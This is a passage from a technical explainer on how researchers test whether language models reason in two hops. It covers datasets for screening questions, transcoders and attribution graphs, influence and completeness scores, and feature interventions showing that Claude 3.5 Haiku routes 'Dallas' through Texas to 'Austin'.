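Most researchers start from an existing dataset. One of the best known is TwoHopFact, which Yang and colleagues built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They chose the relations by hand, picked entities with many reference links and wrote one template for each relation. The dataset contains 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer" and "birth city of novel's author".

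TwoHopFact was built to cover a wide range of questions, with little filtering for shortcuts. One prompt is "The president of Somalia was born in the country of", and the answer is "Somalia". Another asks for the birth country of the author of *Christine*, which a model could get right by ignoring the novel and guessing the United States. The facts also date from January 2022, so the dataset gives Moon Jae-in as the president of South Korea, although he left office that May. Researchers still use TwoHopFact because it labels the bridge for every question. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), for example, trains probes on the dataset's single-hop questions.

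The original results are now mainly of historical interest. In Llama 2 models, signs of both hops appeared together on about 40% of prompts, compared with 25% expected by chance. Results varied much more between types of question. At most 12 of the 52 types passed a stricter threshold of 64%, and which ones passed depended on the model.

Later datasets do more to remove shortcuts. Biran and colleagues collected 82,020 questions from Wikidata and filtered them with their two shortened prompts, which left a different subset for each model. SOCRATES, another dataset from 2024, excludes questions whose subject and answer appear together in large public text collections. It has 7,232 questions of 17 types. Among questions for which they could recall both facts, the best models answered about 80% correctly when the bridge was a country but only about 5% when it was a year. Testing only geography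 questions could easily make latent two-hop reasoning seem routine.

The drop in measured success after filtering depends on the questions and on which shortcut the filter removes. *Lessons from studying two-hop latent reasoning* cites evidence that memorised answers explain much, but not all, of models' success at two-hop questions, and adds that searching training data at this scale is too difficult to support strong conclusions. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, by contrast, removing the 7.9% of questions where the answer stayed the same after the subject was changed only lowered accuracy from 75% to 74%. That small drop is good evidence against guessing from the relations, but the check can't detect memorised links.

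Newer models do much better, even on questions designed to resist shortcuts. On Greenblatt's dataset, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Scores also depend on which facts the questions use. When Greenblatt kept only facts he considered especially prominent, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%.

*ImplicitHop* (2026) tested three current models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, on Wikidata questions for which they knew every fact needed. The models correctly answered 37–64% of the two-hop questions from memory. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, mixed in with 16 decoy chains, they correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three hops. They can follow a chain without writing out the steps, but they seem to have trouble chaining facts from memory. Results on supplied facts are therefore a poor guide to how a model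 answers the Dallas question.

### When a model fails the first step but gets the answer

Asking for the first fact separately might also show whether the model reasoned its way to the answer or recalled it. If it answers the whole question correctly but can't name the bridge, it may never have used the bridge. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) tried this in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, using questions about supplied documents. For one question, the model had to name a government position held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The first document identified the actress as Shirley Temple, and the second listed her posts, including Chief of Protocol of the United States.

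They took questions from two English datasets and discarded any that the tested models could answer with one or more of the necessary documents missing. This left 1,312 questions, 803 of them with two hops. They translated everything into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, so that the question and the two documents could be in different languages. The main model was Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

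The table gives the share of correctly answered two-hop questions for which the model failed the first sub-question ("Who played Corliss Archer?") but passed the second:

| Language of the question | Documents in the same language | At least one document in another language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7% | 12% |
| French | 19% | 23% |
| Russian | 12% | 15% |
| Arabic | 10% | 25% |
| Chinese | 16% | 33% |

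The model failed only the second sub-question much less often, in at most 5% of cases. Conversely, of the two-hop questions that the model got wrong, it had answered both sub-questions correctly in 3–18% of cases, depending on the languages.

To test whether the model had skipped the first document, Meng and colleagues removed pieces of the text, measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell, and compared the total effect of each document. When the model had failed the first sub-question, the first document still accounted for at least a third of the combined effect, and usually for a larger share than when the model had passed. Accuracy on these questions also fell when they added other documents, and fell further when those documents covered topics similar to the first one's. They conclude that the model reasons across both documents, but not by a process that matches the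 sub-questions.

Some of this was inevitable, because they had already removed the questions a model could answer without the first document. The measurement also covers the whole document, not just the name "Shirley Temple". The first document describes the star of *Kiss and Tell* as a 17-year-old in 1945, which might be enough to connect her with the actress in the second document.

A model that fails the sub-question may have skipped the step, but it may also have represented the bridge too weakly to name it and still strongly enough to find the right facts. Or it could have given the name in a form that the scoring rejected. Names have several spellings in Arabic and Chinese, and Meng and colleagues found that answers in the wrong language became more common in Arabic, Chinese and Russian when the documents were in other languages. Such rejections could explain some of the high rates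 in the right-hand column, though probably not the 19% for documents and questions that were all in French.

Passing the sub-question is just as inconclusive, because the model may know the bridge but not recall it while answering the longer question. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* examined 1,302 facts about who wrote a work, all of which Qwen2.5-7B could recall. When the prompt asked directly who wrote the work, the logit lens showed the author among the ten most likely tokens for 78% of the facts. With prompts of the form "The person who wrote [the work] died in", the author was among the top ten for at most 0.1% of the facts in any layer examined. The logit lens can miss information that is present, but replacing the activations at that point with the model's own representation of the author raised accuracy on 758 two-hop questions from 27% to 39%. The bridge therefore seems to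 have been missing or unusable in at least some cases.

The sub-question is a better test of whether the model can recall a fact than of how it answers the two-hop question, because a different prompt sets off a different computation. Researchers should set aside two-hop questions when the model gets the sub-question wrong, but should not count them as shortcuts. Finding out how the model handled those two-hop questions requires examining its activations while it answers them.

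### Three questions, screened

The three candidates below are a prompt from TwoHopFact, the Dallas question, and a question built from Greenblatt's templates. The entries are expectations for a large model, and a researcher would have to confirm them for the model under study.

| Check | "The president of Somalia was born in the country of" | "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" | "The element whose atomic number is the age at which Joseph Haydn died is" |
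|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge and answer | The president; Somalia | Texas; Austin | 77; iridium |
| Knows both facts | Depends on the date of its training data | Yes | Probably |
| Can guess without the subject | No | Unlikely | No |
| Can guess without the first relation | Yes, by copying "Somalia" | Probably | No |
| Subject and answer often appear together | They are the same word | Yes | No |
| Partner question | Poor, as another country's name could also be copied | Oakland: California, Sacramento | Lord Byron: 36, krypton |
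| Decision | Reject | Reject | Accept |

The Somalia question fails because the answer is in the prompt. A model could answer correctly without identifying the president, and changing the country would change the answer whether or not the model had identified one.

The Dallas question has a good partner and a bridge that most models know, but its subject and answer appear together too often. A correct answer therefore adds little to an estimate of how often the model reasons in two steps. The question can still be a useful case study, because a researcher can look for both routes and measure how much each contributes.

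Hardly any text would connect Haydn with iridium, and the possible answers are spread over dozens of elements. The drawback is that many models will fail this question even if they know Haydn's age at death and the atomic number of iridium, so it has to be left out of the test set for those models. A model might also work out the age by subtracting 1732 from 1809, which would add a step before the bridge. The swap would still work, since replacing 77 with 36 should still change the answer to krypton.

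## Building an attribution graph for a two-hop question

Once a question has passed screening, a researcher can look for the steps the model took to reach its answer. To do this, Ameisen and colleagues rewrite the model for one prompt at a time so that each value of interest is a sum of contributions from earlier in the computation. If "Dallas" contributes to a Texas feature, and that feature contributes to "Austin", both contributions appear as terms in these sums. The MLP layers make this difficult because their neurons mix many concepts and combine them nonlinearly, so the method starts by training a substitute for them.

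### Training the transcoder

The substitute is a transcoder, which imitates an MLP layer using a large number of features, only a few of them active at once. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, worked out how to trace circuits with the basic version. Given the vector x that an MLP layer takes as input, the transcoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

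TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The ReLU function turns negative values into zero, so a feature is either off or positive. Row i of the matrix W_enc is the feature's encoder vector, which determines what activates it. Column i of W_dec is its decoder vector, which is what the feature adds to the residual stream when active. The b terms are constant offsets. Training minimises

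‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the first term is the gap between the real MLP output and the imitation, and the second is the sum of the activations multiplied by a constant λ. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse imitation.

An older tool, the sparse autoencoder, also produces features, but it reconstructs activations from the same activations. It can show that a layer's output represents Texas without showing how the layer computed that from its input. A transcoder predicts the layer's output from its input, so its features stand in for the layer's computation. Transcoder features don't seem harder to interpret than autoencoder features. When Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, they could interpret 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the autoencoder's.

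The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of Ameisen and colleagues lets a feature read from one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. Models often amplify the same piece of information in layer after layer, and a per-layer transcoder needs a new copy of the feature each time. A cross-layer transcoder can cover the whole series with one feature. For layer ℓ,

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ.

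Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and a(ℓ) is the list of feature activations there. W_dec(k→ℓ) holds the decoder vectors through which layer k's features write to layer ℓ, and ŷ(ℓ) is the resulting estimate of the true MLP output y(ℓ). JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. The training loss has two parts again:

L = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i(ℓ)‖ · a_i(ℓ)).

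In the second part, ‖W_dec,i(ℓ)‖ is the length of feature i's concatenated decoder vectors. Without this factor, shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors would lower the penalty but leave the output the same. The tanh function rises quickly and then levels off at 1, at a rate set by the constant c, so the penalty is close to a count of active features.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on a small research model with 18 layers. The largest CLT for the small model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Even with 30 million features, the Haiku CLT had an error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 features active per token.

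### From the transcoder to a linear model

The next step replaces every MLP output with the transcoder's output, which gives a "replacement model". With the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors build up across layers because a small error in an early layer changes the input to every later layer.

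A substitute that is wrong half the time can't explain much, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and fix all attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from that run. The normalisation factors are measures of the residual stream vector's size, and the model divides the vector by them before a layer reads it. At every layer and token position, they also add an error term equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's estimate. The resulting local replacement model has exactly the same outputs as the original. The outputs would match however bad the transcoder was, because the error terms supply whatever it missed.

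Freezing the attention weights and normalisation factors allows contributions to add up. An attention head's output is a weight multiplied by some copied content, and normally both depend on the features. Suppose a state feature affects both a head's attention weight on "Dallas" and what the head copies from there. Part of the feature's effect is then a product of two changes, and there is no unique way to split that product between them. If the weight is fixed at 0.7, the head passes on 0.7 times whatever it copies, and each feature's share of that is well defined. A frozen normalisation factor is likewise a constant multiplier.

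Transcoder features replace the MLPs, which removes the MLPs' own nonlinearity. The only nonlinearity left is the threshold inside each feature, so the method explains the feature's value before the threshold, called its preactivation.

The drawback is that the graph can't explain the attention weights, which are sometimes important to the answer. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on tokens that follow "(b)", but it didn't show how the model had arrived at 1945.

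### Computing the edges

The graph has nodes for active features, prompt tokens, error terms and candidate next tokens. A feature active at two token positions gets two nodes. The edge from a source s to a target t is

edge(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t),

where a_s is the source's activation on this prompt and w(s → t) is the effect of one unit of that activation on the target. For token and error nodes, which have no activation, the vector they add to the residual stream takes the place of a_s and the decoder.

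In the simplest case, two per-layer features at the same token position with no attention head between them, w is the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. It is large when what the source writes is what activates the target. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that this product is the same for every prompt, and only the activation varies. For cross-layer features and effects that travel between positions, the formula becomes

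w(s → t) = Σ_ℓ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ→t) e_t.

The sum covers every layer ℓ that the source writes to before the target reads. For each layer, d_s(ℓ) is the source's decoder vector, and e_t is the target's encoder vector. J(ℓ→t) is the linear map from where the source writes to where the target reads. It adds up all the routes through residual connections and frozen attention heads but excludes routes through other features, which appear in the graph as chains of edges.

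A feature's preactivation is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a Texas feature has an activation of 4, and its weight to a "say Austin" feature (one that promotes the token "Austin") is 0.5. The edge between them is then 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the remaining edges are 1.5 and −0.5, the preactivation of "say Austin" is 2 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 3.

Linearity also reduces the computation needed to build the graph. In the local replacement model, one backward pass from a target gives the exact edges from every node before it, though these edges may not be exact for the original model. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, contrast this method with earlier work that deleted features one at a time and reran the model for each.

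The researcher also has to decide which output to explain. By default, Hanna and colleagues' software starts from the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those already cover 95% of the probability. According to Decode Research's *Releases*, a version from February 2026 can also start from the difference between two tokens. This helps because a graph for "Austin" includes everything that promotes capital cities in general. In a graph for "Austin" minus "Sacramento", features that promote both equally cancel out, and the rest better explains why the model chose the Texan capital.

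### Adding up influence over all routes

The Dallas prompt is only about ten tokens long, but at roughly a hundred active features per token, its graph would have around a thousand feature nodes, too many to read by eye. Researchers therefore need to measure how much each node affects the answer, both directly and indirectly.

Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and then scale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. They put the results in a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. (This A has nothing to do with attention weights.) An entry of A is the source's share of the target's direct input. Multiplying A by itself gives the two-step routes, with the shares multiplied along each route and then added up. A³ gives the three-step routes, and so on. The total is the indirect influence matrix

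B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. Information in the graph only moves forward, so there are no loops and the series ends at the longest route. The row of B for the "Austin" logit gives each node's influence on that answer. If the graph covers several candidate answers, the method averages their rows, weighted by the answers' probabilities.

Here is an invented graph for the Dallas question. "Dallas" and "capital" are prompt tokens, while Texas and "say Austin" are features.

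| Node | Direct inputs | Influence on the "Austin" logit |
|---|---|---|
| "Austin" logit | "say Austin" 0.5, Texas 0.3, "Dallas" 0.2 | – |
| "say Austin" | Texas 0.6, "capital" 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Texas | "Dallas" 0.8, error 0.2 | 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.60 |
| "capital" | none | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |
| "Dallas" | none | 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68 |
| Error | none | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |

All the influence on the answer comes from the nodes without inputs, so their influences sum to 1 (0.20 + 0.68 + 0.12). Of the 0.68 from "Dallas", 0.48 (about 71%) passes through Texas and 0.2 goes directly to the answer.

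That 71% comes from dividing up the edges of a rewritten model, without intervening on the original, so it is better to treat it as a prediction of what a swap will show than as a measurement of the mediated share.

The error node contributes 0.12 through Texas, and nobody can trace the source of that influence because error nodes have no inputs. That 0.12 could be information about Dallas that the transcoder failed to capture. If all of it was, the true influence of "Dallas" would be 0.80, with 0.60 passing through Texas.

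### What absolute values hide

Taking absolute values hides whether an edge promotes or suppresses an answer. Suppose the raw edges into the "Austin" logit are +5 from "say Austin", +3 from Texas and +2 from "Dallas". Dividing by their total of 10 gives the shares in the table. Now suppose the edge from "Dallas" is −2 instead, perhaps because the model has learned not to answer a question about one city with another. The shares and the influence of 0.68 stay the same, even though the direct route that looked like a shortcut to "Austin" now suppresses it.

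Opposing edges cause a similar problem. If one feature adds 6 to the logit and another subtracts 6, they cancel, but both rank among the most influential nodes. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative. This removes features that only appear to support the answer, but it also removes any real suppression. The edges keep their signs, so it is safest to use influence to find the important routes and then check the sign of every edge along them. Two suppressing edges in a row would also promote the answer, as when "Dallas" suppresses a feature that suppresses "Austin".

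By default, the graph includes only active features, so checking the signs won't reveal a feature that another has switched off completely. Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem when studying why Haiku answers some questions and declines others. The important step was that features for known entities switched off "can't answer" features. They found these by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name. For two-hop questions, the Oakland partner prompt could be used for the same kind of comparison.

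### How much of the computation the graph covers

Two scores measure how far a graph depends on error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes the replacement score as the fraction of end-to-end paths, from prompt tokens to output, that run entirely through features. In terms of influence,

replacement = influence of tokens / (influence of tokens + influence of errors).

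For the completeness score, take each node's input edges and find the fraction that comes from features or tokens instead of errors. Then average these fractions, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output:

completeness = Σ_t [influence of t × non-error share of t's input] / Σ_t [influence of t].

(Graph completeness is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit, where a lower score is better.) In the invented graph, the replacement score is 0.68 + 0.20 = 0.88. Only the Texas feature has any input from an error. With the "Austin" logit itself given a weight of 1, the completeness score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.6), or about 0.94. A route that is mostly explained counts partially toward completeness, while the replacement score treats any influence that originates in an error as unexplained.

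Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for the 18-layer model on the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which it completes with "telephone":

| Transcoder (10 million features) | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, but the replacement scores are far apart, probably because routes through a per-layer graph have more steps. If about 80% of the input at each step comes from features or tokens, a two-step route retains about 64% and a four-step route about 41%. Errors matter more for a chain of reasoning than for a single association, so the replacement score is the more important of the two for two-hop questions.

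Some prompts produce too many error nodes for the graph to explain the model's behaviour. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled capitals and misspelt words, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, and they couldn't trace why the model refused. A plain English sentence about Dallas is much closer to the transcoder's training text, so errors should be less of a problem.

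As with circuit faithfulness, a high score does not show that Texas is a faithful step, because a graph with only one edge, from "Dallas" to "Austin", would score 1 on both measures.

### Pruning and grouping

To make the graph readable, Ameisen and colleagues keep the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80% of the total influence. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share by the influence of its target, and keep the top edges that account for about 98% of the total score. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

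The table shows the effect of different node thresholds on a prompt that asks the 18-layer model to complete the acronym of an invented security group:

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning lowers completeness because the scores treat pruned nodes as errors. In the invented graph, removing "say Austin" would turn its 0.5 into unexplained influence, and the replacement score would drop from 0.88 to 0.44. The influence of "Dallas" would then be 0.2 directly and 0.24 through Texas, so the share through Texas would appear to fall from 71% to 55%, although the model had not changed. It makes sense to calculate such shares on the full graph and use the pruned one for reading.

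Even a pruned graph usually contains several features that seem to represent one idea. In a prompt containing the word "Digital", Ameisen and colleagues found three features for that word in different cases and contexts, all with positive edges to the same later nodes, and combined them into a supernode. To calculate the edges between supernodes, they summed the contributions of all members of the source group and averaged over the members of the target group, giving more weight to members that receive more of their input from outside that group.

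Researchers do this grouping by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed. Grouping therefore depends on judgement, and mistakes matter especially in a two-hop test. A feature that is active on texts about Austin's city government might seem to belong with Texas, but including it would put part of the answer into the supposed intermediate step. To guard against this, a researcher can check which words each feature directly promotes and exclude from the Texas group any feature that promotes "Austin" much more than "Houston" or "Dallas".

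*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) notes that Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, counts only grouped features when it scores a subgraph. The same graph will therefore score lower there if the researcher has grouped only the nodes that seemed interesting.

### Cross-layer or per-layer

The evidence so far suggests that cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) produce better graphs than per-layer transcoders. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues compared designs on GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. CLTs generally achieved higher replacement scores for a given number of active features, even when both kinds had the same number of parameters, but per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse.

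Methods that take less compute had mixed results in closing the gap. Adding a direct linear connection from a per-layer transcoder's input to its output reduced the reconstruction error, but generally didn't improve the replacement score. On GPT-2, the same group also trained transcoders further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. A replacement model can evidently get better at imitating the original's output without its features explaining more of the computation. For sparsity, the group recommends training a transcoder with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the excess.

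The drawback of a CLT is its size. Each feature needs a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to, so a CLT has about L/2 times as many decoder parameters as per-layer transcoders with the same number of features, where L is the number of layers. For an 18-layer model, that is about nine times as many. Ameisen and colleagues still found that CLTs did at least as well as per-layer transcoders for the same training compute, because they needed fewer features.

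In a two-hop test, a cross-layer feature at "Dallas" can write directly to much later layers, so it may skip steps that the original model takes one at a time. A per-layer graph is messier but follows the model's own sequence of layers more closely. If both kinds of transcoder exist for a model, it's worth building both graphs. If Texas is on the main path in one graph and absent from the other, the choice of transcoder may explain the difference.

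### Tools, models and costs

Few researchers now need to train anything themselves. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the release of circuit-tracer, a library by Hanna and colleagues that computes, prunes and displays graphs and lets users change feature values. The library works only on models that have public weights and trained transcoders. The table draws on *circuit-tracer*, the library's page on PyPI (the main index of Python packages), and on Decode Research's release notes.

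| Model | Parameters | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | Per-layer; cross-layer with 426,000 or 2.5 million features |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Per-layer; cross-layer |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 8 billion | Per-layer |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | Per-layer |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | Per-layer |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | Cross-layer |

Google DeepMind trained the Gemma 3 transcoders, and its *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) says the release also includes cross-layer transcoders. Using Gemma 3 requires a slower, still experimental version of the library's backend. Decode Research also reports a bug, fixed in January 2026, that inflated the error nodes in some Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 graphs. The bug affected transcoders with the extra linear connection, so anyone using an earlier graph built with those transcoders should recompute it.

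Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma 2 and up to 40 GB for larger models. Google's free Colab service provides enough for Gemma 2. Neuronpedia produces graphs for Gemma 2 (2B) and Qwen3 (4B) in a browser, without programming or a GPU of your own. Lin, Chanin and Hanna added graphs for Qwen3 (1.7B) that include nodes for attention (*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, 2026).

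Training a new CLT takes more work, though less than it used to. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 (2B) would take about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia AI chip. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and three times as much training text, they estimated 3,844 hours. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) describe an open library for training CLTs. They used it to train one with about a million features for Llama 3.2 (1B) in 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 chip-hours. Compression cut the storage needed for the model's activations from about 20 TB to about 4 TB. They report replacement scores of around 0.8 and completeness scores of around 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, but these are not comparable with the scores for the 18-layer model because the models and prompts differ.

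The choice of model depends on the question as well as the budget. Gemma 2 (2B) is the easiest to start with because it has both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, and Hanna and colleagues have published a graph of the Dallas prompt for it. But a model of that size will probably fail harder questions, such as the one about Haydn and iridium. Harder questions need the larger Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, whose ready-made transcoders are mostly per-layer. Graphs built with per-layer transcoders are likely to have longer paths and more influence from error nodes.

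## A worked case: tracing Dallas, Texas and Austin

In the best-known application of these methods, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". They traced the answer with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features, then changed some of those features inside Haiku to test whether the model behaved as the resulting graph predicted.

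### Labelling and grouping the features

The features in a new graph are numbered but unlabeled. To label one, a researcher reads text snippets that activate it, from strongest activation to weakest, and checks which tokens it directly promotes or suppresses. Ameisen and colleagues found two kinds of feature easiest to label. Input features, common in early layers, are active on particular words, such as "Dallas". Output features, common in late layers, promote particular words, and their labels start with "say", as in "say Austin".

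Features in the middle layers are more abstract, so Ameisen and colleagues sometimes label them partly by their connections in the graph. This is fine for exploring but risky when testing for two-hop reasoning. If a researcher labels a feature "Texas" partly because it sits between "Dallas" and "Austin", they have assumed the step that the graph is supposed to reveal. The label is more convincing if it is based only on the texts that activate the feature, such as passages about Houston, the Alamo and Texan law.

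The texts can mislead too. In two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues took one feature to represent sums ending in 5, based on its texts, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They found the mistake because they could check the feature against every possible sum, but nobody can check a Texas feature that thoroughly.

The next step is to group the features into supernodes, because models rarely have one feature per concept. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. They want the members of a supernode to activate one another and to push later nodes in the same direction, but they don't strictly require the members to have similar meanings. Their group for Michael Jordan included a feature that responded more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. Patel, Zhang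 and Hu (2026) estimate in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that annotating a whole graph by hand takes one to two hours.

### The routes from Dallas to Austin

In the finished graph, "Dallas" features activate a group of Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capital cities. Both groups promote "Austin", directly and by activating a "say Austin" group. Another edge runs from "Dallas" to "say Austin", skipping Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku performs genuine two-step reasoning on this prompt, alongside a shortcut.

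The indirect and direct routes to "Austin" work differently. In the indirect route, suppose a "say Austin" feature becomes active only when its input exceeds 4, and the Texas and "say a capital" groups supply 3 each. Either group alone leaves the feature off, but together they supply 6 and switch it on. This resembles a table lookup in which "Texas" and "capital" together give "Austin". The direct edges just add to the score of "Austin", as the parallel-constraints account describes, and the Texas features probably add something to the score of "Houston" too. Since the graph contains both routes, it can't be used to decide between serial composition and parallel constraints, but it is evidence against a purely memorised link.

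Lindsey and colleagues also built a graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". It had the same structure, with California in place of Texas and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". This gave them California features to use in a swap.

### Changing features inside the model

A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on the original. They used a procedure called constrained patching, which starts with a normal run of the model to record the output of every MLP layer. The researcher then chooses a range of layers and recalculates the MLP outputs there as if a feature had been M times as active as it really was:

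new output(ℓ) = recorded output(ℓ) + (M − 1) · a · d(ℓ).

Here, a is the feature's activation and d(ℓ) is its decoder vector for layer ℓ. In a second run, the researcher holds the MLPs in the range at these new outputs and lets the later MLPs recompute theirs. The attention patterns stay fixed at their values from the first run. To insert an inactive feature, the researcher adds its decoder vectors multiplied by a chosen activation.

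Calculating each layer's output in advance avoids counting the same effect twice, which can happen with the simpler method of adding the change at every layer while the model runs. Suppose a Texas feature writes to layers 8 and 9, and in the original model, layer 9 adds information about Texas because layer 8 did. Changing layer 8 already changes layer 9's output, so adding the feature's own change at layer 9 would double the effect.

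Ameisen and colleagues also describe iterative patching, which recalculates the features within the range so they can respond to the change. This captures more of the change's effects, but it encodes and decodes features repeatedly, so errors can build up. The circuit-tracer library of Hanna and colleagues uses iterative patching by default and offers constrained patching as an option, so comparing results requires knowing which method each study used.

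The effect measured with constrained patching depends heavily on the last layer of the range. If the range ends too early, it leaves out much of the Texas features' output. If it includes the layers that contain the "say Austin" features, the MLPs there keep making their recorded contributions to "Austin", regardless of changes to the Texas features. In an acronym prompt studied by Ameisen and colleagues, the features for the word "Analytics" work mainly through other features in layer 13 and beyond, so the effect of inhibiting the "Analytics" features levels off before layer 13 and shrinks as the range extends further. The researchers typically try several ranges and keep the one with the largest effect.

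They also have to choose a strength, M. Setting M to 0 removes a feature, but this often isn't enough to change the model's answer, so they usually set M to a negative number. With M = −1, the formula subtracts the feature's contribution twice, once to remove it and once more to push the activations in the opposite direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that removal alone is too weak because their features capture only part of the mechanism. The size of the supernode also matters. In the acronym graph, a supernode with a single feature had only a minor effect at −1 but a noticeable one at −5.

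Negative values put the model in an unnatural state, since no ordinary prompt can make a transcoder feature negative. So if the model stops answering "Austin" when its Texas features are set to −1, this is weaker evidence than if it stopped when they were set to 0.

### Inhibiting one group at a time

Lindsey and colleagues inhibited each supernode in turn and measured the effects on the other supernodes and on the answer. Inhibiting "Dallas" made "Texas" and "say Austin" less active but had little effect on "say a capital". Inhibiting "capital" made "say a capital" and "say Austin" less active and left "Texas" largely unchanged. These results fit a graph in which Haiku identifies the state and the type of answer separately and then combines them.

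The answers also changed in sensible ways. Inhibiting "Dallas" led Haiku to name the capitals of other states, and inhibiting "say a capital" led it to give completions that weren't capitals.

Some of these results were almost certain in advance. With attention frozen, the intervention measures nearly the same linear effect as a direct edge in the graph. If a target feature reads from a layer within the patched range, agreement with the graph's direct effects is guaranteed. Ameisen and colleagues say such effects come "for free". The real test is whether the effects continue further along the path.

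They might not, for two reasons. Mechanisms missing from the graph could outweigh the direct effects that it shows, or the indirect effects could exist only in the replacement model. Applied to the Dallas prompt, this gives roughly the following:

| Observation | Could it easily have come out differently? |
|---|---|
| Inhibiting "Dallas" weakens Texas | No, because the graph has a direct edge |
| Inhibiting "capital" weakens "say a capital" | No, for the same reason |
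| Inhibiting "Dallas" leaves "say a capital" largely unchanged | Only for features that read from layers after the patched range |
| Inhibiting "Dallas" weakens "say Austin" | Partly: the shortcut edge makes some loss likely, but any loss by way of Texas is a real test |
| Inhibiting "Dallas" makes Haiku name other state capitals | Yes |
| Replacing Texas with California makes Haiku answer "Sacramento" | Yes |

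Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence, because they are easy to interpret and unaffected by these artefacts. This is a good rule, but some output changes are more informative than others. Output features promote words directly, so pushing "say a capital" below zero was always likely to make capitals less probable. The result for "Dallas" is more informative because those features are much further from the answer.

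### Swapping Texas for another place

For the swap, Lindsey and colleagues went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas group and activated the California features from the Oakland graph. Haiku answered "Sacramento". They repeated this with features from four other prompts:

| City in the other prompt | Features inserted | Haiku's answer to the Dallas prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | Sacramento |
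| Savannah | Georgia | Atlanta |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | Victoria |
| Shanghai | China | Beijing |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | Constantinople |

The last three rows are striking because the prompt still contains the word "state". The model is also unlikely to answer "Constantinople", the capital of a medieval empire, by accident.

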